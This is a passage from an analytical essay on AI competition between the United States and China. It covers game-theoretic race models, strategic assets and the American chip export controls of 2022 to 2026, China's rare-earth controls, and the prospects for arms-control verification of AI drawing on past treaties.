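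*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that slowly learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to wait or deploy it. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster. Making the most powerful version somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this effect risk compensation. Once the technology is so safe that both states would deploy it anyway, further safety improvements only reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already willing to take the risk. A partial improvement is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals that were still holding back.

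The kind of safety that improves also matters. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, faster safety research raises the level of capability that firms can reach without danger, so they give up less by pacing themselves and pacing is easier to sustain. Even so, it does not always remove the risk of a race. In the two-state example, the engineers only made rushing less dangerous. Research that helps careful developers go faster is therefore more promising than research that makes careless ones slightly less likely to fail. Gan also finds that safety work has a limited effect if speed stays the same. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 per cent, while a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 per cent.

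Stafford and his colleagues disagree with the early models about close races. Armstrong and his co-authors found that a leader becomes reckless when a rival is close behind. In Stafford's model, the rival can be more dangerous when it is further back, provided that it hates losing and still has some chance of winning with a technology it barely understands. A rival that catches up can compete more safely, and one that falls too far behind gives up. The models differ because a weaker team can never win by luck in Armstrong's, while a laggard in Stafford's can deploy early and hope the technology works.

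A great power that holds its rival back may push the rival to give up or to gamble, and may not know which until it is too late. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a third possibility, in which the lagging power agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### Whether there is a finish line

Most of these models have a single prize that goes to whoever finishes first. That suits the first atomic bomb better than it suits electricity, which many countries adopted over several decades without any of them winning it. The two-state example shows how much this assumption matters. Let the loser get something, or lose something, instead of getting nothing:

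| What coming second is worth | Both rush if D is | Care and rushing can each last if D is | Care always pays if D is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, half the prize | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 0 | below 1.1 | 1.1 to 2.7 | above 2.7 |
| −1, a loss as large as the prize | below 3.2 | 3.2 to 6.4 | above 6.4 |

When the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize (D = 1), both states rush if second place is worth nothing, but being careful is always the better choice if second place is worth half the prize. The chance of disaster and the lack of a world government are the same in both cases.

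A general-purpose technology probably belongs nearer the top row for most of its economic uses, since a country slightly behind may still gain more than the leader by using the technology more widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that loses but avoids disaster gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is small, a country gives up little by pausing, so a moratorium can be in its interest.

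*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, disputing the common intuition that a big enough disaster would restrain a race. It argues that states will drop their safety measures to go faster if they think the loss from coming second is infinite. A finite loss can be enough. In the two-state example, a state does better by rushing if coming second is at least half as bad as a disaster, however terrible the disaster is. But it is hard to see why a nuclear power would fear second place that much unless it thought the winner could disarm it.

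Slow diffusion also means that states compete many times, over many uses. Suppose the two-state contest repeats, with D at 0.5, so that each round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that rushes against a careful rival gets 0.62 instead of 0.5 in that round. If the rival then rushes in every later round, the first state gets 0.2 in each of them. The first state therefore loses overall by rushing if each round matters at least 29 per cent as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation deters rushing only if states can see each other rush and if both can still compete after a disaster, which might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

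Competitors still have an incentive to race when there is no finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and never finish, but they still race when the risk of disaster is low. A technology with many uses can also involve smaller races that do end. For example, the first state to find a flaw in a rival's military network can exploit it before the rival repairs it, even if both countries take decades to reorganise their offices around AI.

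### The dispute over the words "race" and "arms race"

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding objected in 2018 that talk of an AI arms race encouraged zero-sum thinking about a technology that could benefit both the United States and China, and that it obscured how closely the two countries' AI industries depended on each other. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that the term was wrong because in an arms race rival states build up weapons unusually fast, and military spending on AI was too small to qualify. He objected mainly to the word "arms", and still worried that armed forces would put unsafe systems into service for fear of falling behind, which is the danger that most of the models describe.

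*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), published by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs in July 2026, makes a partial version of the same criticism. It argues that there are two contests. Most countries cannot control every part of the AI supply chain, so they compete over the terms on which they depend on others. They can still get most of the military and economic benefits by adapting open models, which Späth estimates catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months. But Späth calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the loss from coming second grows over time.

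Späth's evidence makes the second claim doubtful. If open models keep catching up within months, China benefits too, since Chinese companies make the best open models. According to figures Späth cites, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent. That is a large advantage, but it does not end the race. A loss that grows over time may be a good reason to hurry, but it does not mean that the winner takes everything.

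Those who expect a decisive lead reply that the gap between first and second could suddenly matter much more. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of current progress. AI systems can also copy themselves, so a state that reached superintelligence first could have vast numbers of AI researchers and hackers at work before its rival had any. On this view, the slow diffusion of earlier technologies such as electricity is a poor guide to AI's future.

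This is the strongest case for the word "race", but it needs more than rapid progress. The leader would have to turn better models into power before the follower's models improved in the same way, and three months is a short time to build weapons or reorganise an army. Rendall et al. mention sceptics, including Scharre and Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. An advantage based mostly on software would avoid many production delays, but it would also be easier to steal than one that depended on factories.

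A government can start a race by wrongly believing that the race has a finish line. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thinks coming second is worth very little. In the two-state example, suppose D is 2 and one state believes that losing would harm it as much as winning would benefit it. That state will rush whatever its rival does. The rival may think that coming second would do it no harm and prefer that both be careful, but once it expects the first state to rush, its best response is to rush as well.

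## Competition by denial: strategic assets and export controls

A state that wants to stay ahead can speed up its own work or slow down its rival's. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China by withholding the chips that train and run AI models. China has answered by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Withholding a product also costs the seller money, so a government has to decide which of its exports are worth restricting.

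### What makes an asset strategic

Officials often call a technology strategic when they only mean that it is important. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test. An asset is strategic if it has large effects on national rivalry that firms and individual military organisations would neglect if left to themselves, so that national leaders have to pay attention to it. They sum this up as:

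strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's value to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, so the people who make or buy the asset have no reason to consider it. Nationalisation, which here does not mean public ownership, is the degree to which those effects stay with a country and its allies instead of reaching its rivals too.

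Because the three factors are multiplied, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry units need machine guns, but most states can easily buy or build them. Basic medical research has large benefits that no firm can capture, but rivals share them. With made-up scores between 0 and 1, advanced chips might get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58, and medical research 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08.

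Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an asset can have such externalities:

- **Cumulative logic.** Early success makes later success easier, so newcomers face high barriers. Only a handful of firms can make advanced jet engines, because the research is so expensive and each design builds on experience with earlier ones.
- **Infrastructure logic.** The benefits spread across many industries or branches of the military, and whoever pays for the asset captures only some of them. Railways are an example. So is radar, in which Germany had an early lead over Britain. The German navy did not share its work with the air force, and when radar detected British bombers two days after Britain declared war, no German fighters went up to meet them.
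- **Dependency logic.** A few suppliers control something that has no good substitute. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, until a British blockade cut off the supply in the First World War. A firm that imports such a product considers its own losses from a cut-off but not the nation's.

The infrastructure logic applies the economists' argument about general-purpose technologies to rivalry between countries. Export controls rest mainly on the dependency logic, which can conflict with the cumulative logic. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chip-making equipment. Refusing to sell to China would exploit China's dependence, but it would also cost those firms revenue and could help their European and Japanese competitors.

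### Jet engines and cash registers

Britain and the United States had a similar argument in the 1950s over the Avon, an advanced Rolls-Royce jet engine. Britain wanted to sell its new Comet airliner with engines of this type. Engel (2000) explains in *We are not concerned who the buyer is* that Soviet bombers could not reach targets in the continental United States because they lacked such engines. American diplomats argued that joint work on engines gave them a say in British exports. They had reason to worry, since the Soviets had already copied another British engine for their MiG-15 fighter.

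Britain feared that if it held back sales, American firms would take over a key export industry. In 1952 it announced that it would sell to all non-communist countries. The quarrel lasted until 1954, when the Soviet Union revealed engines that were more powerful than the Avon and had been developed without stealing the British design. Stopping the sales would have protected a lead that was about to disappear, though Ding and Dafoe point out that officials could only judge by what they knew at the time.

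In the late 1980s American officials were more worried about Japan. They produced one list of critical technologies after another, often without clearly defining "critical". Analysts who counted trade by whole industries calculated that the United States had a high-tech deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988. Their figures included cash registers and weighing scales because these were classified in the same industry as computers. Counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion.

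Washington made some better choices. It defended its supercomputer makers more firmly than its much larger steel industry, because experience with one generation of supercomputers helped firms build the next, while many countries could make steel. But the Pentagon paid too little attention to software, and its weapons used 400 programming languages and variants. It also overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, until the company announced it was closing. Ding and Dafoe do not claim that applying their test would have made the United States more powerful. One American vulnerability, for example, disappeared without any action by Washington when Japan's economic troubles weakened its machine-tool industry.

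### Which parts of AI a state can withhold

Ding and Dafoe think the infrastructure logic matters most for AI, although the dependency logic gets most of the attention. They apply all three logics to chips, and the cumulative logic to companies with large amounts of data. The table extends their test to other things an AI industry needs or produces.

| Asset | Cumulative | Infrastructure | Dependency |
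|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong: each generation needs vast investment and experience | Strong: better chips improve most electronics | Strong: few firms design them and fewer make them |
| Models | Moderate: leaders earn more to invest, but followers are only months behind | Strong: many industries can build on one model | Strong if the supplier can switch off access, weak for open weights |
| Data | Strong for big platforms, whose users generate more data | Varies: shared scientific data help many users | Weak for public text, stronger for private records |
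| Talent | Strong: experts train one another | Strong: engineers carry methods between firms | Moderate: people can move, but training replacements takes years |
| Energy | Weak: power stations are a mature technology | Strong: the whole economy uses electricity | Weak where a country generates its own |

Chips also score high on nationalisation, because a chip in one country can be used from another only over a network. A model with published weights scores near zero, because any rival can download it. Talent is unusual because a country can deny it to a rival by welcoming skilled migrants. Ding and Dafoe note that the host country also gains from education that another country paid for. The United States can do little about China's abundant electricity. Chips are therefore the most obvious thing for it to withhold.

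Models are much harder to withhold than chips because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a rival has to steal it only once. 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or more than 1,600 tonnes in total. Chips also go out of date, so buyers have to keep getting new ones from the supplier.

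### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can use this kind of dependence. Global networks often come to rely on a few hubs, because firms save money by using the same bank, data cable or supplier as everyone else. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut a rival off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, European sanctions and American pressure led SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

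The chip industry has several such hubs. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States extends its export controls beyond its territory through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a licence for certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or software. It still needs its allies' help, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions on chip-making equipment.

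A government weakens a chokepoint by using it, because customers who are cut off, or fear they will be next, look for another supplier. They have good reason to, because in an anarchic international system no court can guarantee that a foreign government will let the next shipment through.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. In response, Nvidia made versions for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly, and so needed no licence. A year later the administration dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the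 numbers it works with. Data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400. It was too slow to train models well, but its fast memory made it useful for running them. In December 2024 the Biden administration added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The following month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

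The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which offended Beijing, and Chinese regulators told companies not to buy the chips.

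In December 2025 Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China, this time in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Its processing score is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's and over three times the 2023 limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

Chinese companies could still use Blackwell chips by renting them in other countries. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The Commerce Department filed a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

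Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million. About 760 H200 chips would reach it, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between linked sites. Those already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

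The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC's factories. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

A government can check a chip's location more easily than it can identify the chip's user. Malaysia's customs officers can count servers but cannot see which companies are using them over the internet, so the new rule relies on data-centre operators to know their customers and the customers' parent companies. Enforcing it involves some of the same difficulty as controlling models, though renting thousands of chips for months is harder to hide than sending a chatbot a few questions.

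### How many chips went to China

The best figures on licences come from records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms that it says have links to China's military.

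Far fewer chips have reached China than the United States has approved. U.S. records label the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce's export control chief, told Congress in July that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also limiting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive some H200s, but most of the chips each company was licensed to buy had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

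Nvidia's sales to China then rose before stopping. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its latest quarter, but has stopped shipping them and expects no data-centre revenue from China next quarter. If the chips cost between $25,000 and $35,000 each, Nvidia sold 69,000 to 96,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the number approved by May. China therefore gained far less computing power than the approvals suggest, although they do show how far Washington was willing to relax its controls.

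### China's rare-earth controls

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and computer hard drives. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for several days because it had run out of magnets.

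In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to license foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. This claim closely resembled the American rule on foreign goods made with American technology. China would review licence applications connected with advanced chips or military AI case by case. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of that month, China agreed to suspend the October measures for a year. The United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies for the same period.

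Phenomenal World argues that China is better prepared than the United States for a long contest over supply chains. This is probably true for the first year or two, since a car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a Chinese AI company without new chips can keep using its old ones. Over a longer period, the advantage may shift to the United States. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, and other countries know how to refine them, though at greater cost and with more pollution. After China held back supplies during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut its dependence on China from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the next decade or so. The Pentagon has bought a large stake in the company that runs California's Mountain Pass mine and signed a ten-year purchase agreement with it. China, meanwhile, has been trying for more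 than a decade to match the most advanced chip-making machines and has not yet done so.

### Why American policy keeps changing

If anarchy compels states to compete, American export controls should tighten as China becomes more capable, and since 2022 they have tightened overall. Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term expansion, "albeit in fits and starts", under presidents of both parties. Waltz claimed to explain only broad patterns of this kind, so his theory of the international system cannot be expected to predict each licence.

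But anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain on its own why the same administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it in July. The military balance had not changed much in three months. Nvidia's lobbying, China's leverage over rare earths and the prospect of a trade deal better explain the timing.

Huang's argument to Trump obviously served Nvidia's interests, but it also concerned national power. Chinese sales pay for Nvidia's research, and programmers who learn its software are less likely to switch to Chinese chips. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, he was asking the government to protect a cumulative advantage and to preserve China's dependence instead of exploiting it at once. A realist could accept that, but it is harder to explain on these grounds why the government took 25 per cent of the revenue. The charge made American chips less attractive, which worked against keeping Chinese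 companies dependent, and it did not reduce any danger the chips posed.

Bargaining over rare earths fits the theory better. Each government gave up some of its power to hurt the other because it feared retaliation, and neither could turn to a higher authority. But in this case anarchy led to a truce as well as rivalry.

Disputes inside the administration also affected the outcome. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of holding up action on Megaspeed for months. When the remote-access rule finally came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the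 National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

In October 2025, Phenomenal World interpreted the H20 decision as a sign that technology companies seeking new markets were winning the argument against the national security establishment. The November 2026 rule suggests that they had not won it permanently. Rivalry with China explains why the United States has these controls and tends to restore them after each retreat, but money and domestic politics explain much more about how strict they are in any given month.

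### The compute gap

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap is due to chips rather than a lack of electricity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

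Comparing two sites probably exaggerates the national gap, because China's chips are spread over many data centres and its companies rent others abroad. By Späth's figures, the United States has about five times China's total capacity. Export controls explain only part of the difference. Phenomenal World puts China's expected AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion, while four American companies alone were spending $320 billion. Even with free trade in chips, China would probably have had much less computing power than the United States. Some of China's new data centres were also underused.

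Chinese models are between three and nine months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in computing power. If the leading laboratories use five times more computing power each year to train their best models, a country that can use only a fifth as much is only one year behind, other things being equal. Chinese laboratories seem to have done somewhat better, perhaps through more efficient methods, distillation from American models, or chips that are missing from the figures.

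Some of those chips were smuggled. Phenomenal World mentions a black market worth $1 billion, which would be a few tens of thousands of chips. Renting has probably mattered more, since Megaspeed alone bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

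Export controls can work partially, a possibility missing from Phenomenal World's argument about DeepSeek. In that argument, either DeepSeek did without the best American chips, which shows that they are unnecessary, or it got hold of them, which shows that the controls do not work. But buyers of smuggled chips pay more, get fewer and cannot turn to Nvidia for support when the chips break. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

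Chips also matter after a model is trained, because serving users and running AI agents takes computing power. A Chinese company that trains a model almost as good as the best American one may still be unable to serve as many customers. If Ding is right that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it, this limit could be the most important effect of the controls, although it gets less attention than model rankings. Open weights reduce the effect abroad, where others can run Chinese models on their own chips, but not in China.

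### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters say export controls give the United States time to build a larger lead, strengthen its defences or make AI safer. Critics reply that controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they most need by leaving those customers with no better choice. A Chinese internet company that can buy an H200 has little reason to struggle with an unfamiliar Huawei chip. If it can't, it buys from Huawei, which funds the company's next generation of chips and helps it find faults in the current one.

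Both claims can be true. Suppose China makes 20 units of computing power a year and can import another 100. Its own production grows by 40 per cent a year with imports and by 70 per cent without them, because domestic firms then have the market to themselves.

| Years after the ban | China's yearly supply with imports | Yearly supply under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 139 | 58 |
| 4 | 177 | 167 |
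| 5 | 208 | 284 |

The ban greatly reduces China's supply for about four years, after which China has more than it would have had with trade and no longer depends on the United States. The growth rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the ban raised growth only to 50 per cent, China would need between six and seven years to catch up. The evidence so far does not show which case is closer to the truth. James reports that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market by August 2026. But that market excludes most foreign products, so a large share of it does not prove that output is large, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that Huawei still makes far too few chips.

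Chinese leaders wanted their own chips before the United States cut them off. The "Made in China 2025" plan, which aimed to build up ten strategic industries, dates from 2015. American controls have therefore probably sped up the shift to domestic chips rather than caused it. Lifting the controls would not end that shift, since China has now learned that American policy can change within months.

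The value of a few years' delay depends on how quickly AI advances and spreads. If AI will soon be able to improve itself rapidly, as some leading laboratories expect, a large advantage in chips for four years could decide which country has such AI first, and what Huawei can make afterwards would matter little. If AI instead spreads over several decades, as electricity did, four years is a small part of the competition, and the United States may have given up its best means of influence early. People who disagree about chip controls often also disagree about which of these scenarios is more likely.

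Alternating between the two policies is hard to justify on either forecast. Each ban gives Chinese firms a reason to invest in replacements, and each relaxation gives them American chips to use while they do. Switching back and forth also leaves Nvidia unable to plan. After the company stopped its shipments, its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

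## When great powers hold back

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their long-range missiles. Their talks at the time on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled, and two more attempts in the 1980s failed. The same governments took part in both sets of talks, so mutual distrust alone cannot explain why only one succeeded. It was also easier for each side to check the other's missiles than its anti-satellite weapons, and the difficulty of checking is a problem for agreements on AI too.

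### Why some technologies are easier to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains such differences by two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, whereas many military drones look like commercial ones. Distinguishability is also lower when an owner can quickly convert civilian equipment to military use. Integration, an idea taken from economists' work on general-purpose technologies, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

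A treaty needs inspectors when outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. But inspectors see too much if the technology is everywhere. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also learns how many drones the country could build in a war and which factories an enemy would want to bomb.

Suppose an arms treaty is worth 5 to each side, and neither will sign without a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the weapon has no civilian lookalike, satellites may be enough. If satellites cannot identify it at all, and each day of inspection adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a violation, the treaty needs 60 days of inspection a year. If each day reveals secrets worth 0.02, each side loses 1.2 and the treaty is still worthwhile. If each day reveals secrets worth 0.2, the loss is 12 and there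 is no deal. Cutting inspections to 20 days would reduce that loss to 4, but neither side would sign with only a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation.

Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Limits are possible with little or no inspection: battleships, combat aircraft |
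| **They look alike** | Limits are possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | The "dead zone": satellites after 1970, drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology after 1953 |

The test of the theory covered 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some technologies changed groups over time. Missiles, for example, moved to an easier group once American intelligence could tell them apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because both used the same rockets and launch pads, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground, so the United States stopped demanding inspections.

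Satellites became harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a full ban, and that letting inspectors near American satellites might reveal too much about the country's forces.

These two cases are good evidence because the same two governments negotiated over both. The wider pattern is less certain because only five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to ban.

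AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out those that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity. They acknowledge that states may have had little to gain from limiting such technologies. They still expect AI to fall in the dead zone, since its uses look alike from outside and it is spreading through both armies and economies. The many uses of an omni-use technology make inspection burdensome, but more inspection is needed because states can easily switch between uses without any outward sign. They suggest that states try to limit what other states do with AI, rather than what AI they have. Others can then detect a violation by its effects, but only after the damage is done.

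### What past agreements achieved

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships at a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. It did not provide for inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to disguise. The three navies scrapped ships and limited their battleships for more than a decade, although some of the rivalry moved to cruisers, whose numbers the powers did not restrict until 1930. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. After leaving, it secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The powers had reached the agreement without any authority above them, but there was also none to hold Japan to it when its leaders wanted a bigger fleet.

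Nuclear technology needs closer inspection because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium if the International Atomic Energy Agency can check what they do with it. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage. But they raised no wider military concern, and they saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

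In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because inspectors had visited only the sites that Iraq declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is also limited evidence of great-power restraint, because it let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them.

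The chemical industry supplies most of the economy, but armies have used chemical weapons for only a few tasks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit commercial plants. The industry pressed for the rules that protect its trade secrets during these inspections. By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme. Inspection is therefore possible even when a technology has a large civilian industry. AI is harder to restrict because armed forces are adopting it for many purposes, from supply to targeting.

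Biological weapons are the most discouraging precedent for AI. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned its members from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its own programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

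In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for the convention. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats but would expose American biodefence research and trade secrets. The theory predicts both problems for a technology in the dead zone.

The Soviet violation is a problem for the claim that anarchy compels states to compete. The United States gave up a weapon and its main rival cheated for almost twenty years, but the United States suffered no obvious harm and did not restart its own programme. It could do without the weapon because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. There may be no such substitute for AI, which could also strengthen the economy that pays for every other weapon.

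### What inspectors could check in AI

Chips are the best starting point for an inspector because they are physical objects, only a few companies make the best ones, and large numbers of them use a great deal of power. Suppose two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. An Nvidia H200 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in three months. A three-month training run at the limit would therefore take more than 300,000 chips. A site of that size needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and a rival could find it by satellite.

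A state could cheat with fewer chips by training for longer. If the run lasted a year, about 80,000 would be enough. If better methods also halved the necessary calculations each year, after two years a state could train an equally capable model with 20,000 chips. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then pick two consecutive copies at random and repeat the calculations between them to check that the developer had described the run honestly. But these copies are the secrets a rival would most like to steal. A sealed computer could make the comparison and report only whether the results matched, but both governments would have to trust it, and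 each already distrusts the other's chips.

Once a model is trained, a government can run it on far fewer machines, including some inside military networks closed to foreign inspectors. Inspectors would have little chance of confirming that an army does not use a model for targeting, or that an officer approves each strike. Changing a setting may be enough to let the software fire without approval.

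Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism therefore applies more to limits on military uses of AI than to limits on its total scale. A cap on all very large training runs does not require anyone to separate military from civilian models, but it also holds back medicine, science and business. Governments can check a broad limit like this more easily than a narrow one, but they find it harder to accept.

### American and Chinese diplomacy since 2024

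The United States and China have so far limited themselves to narrow promises. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle rather than a treaty, and it did not stop either side from using AI in the warning systems and intelligence reports that a leader would rely on in a crisis.

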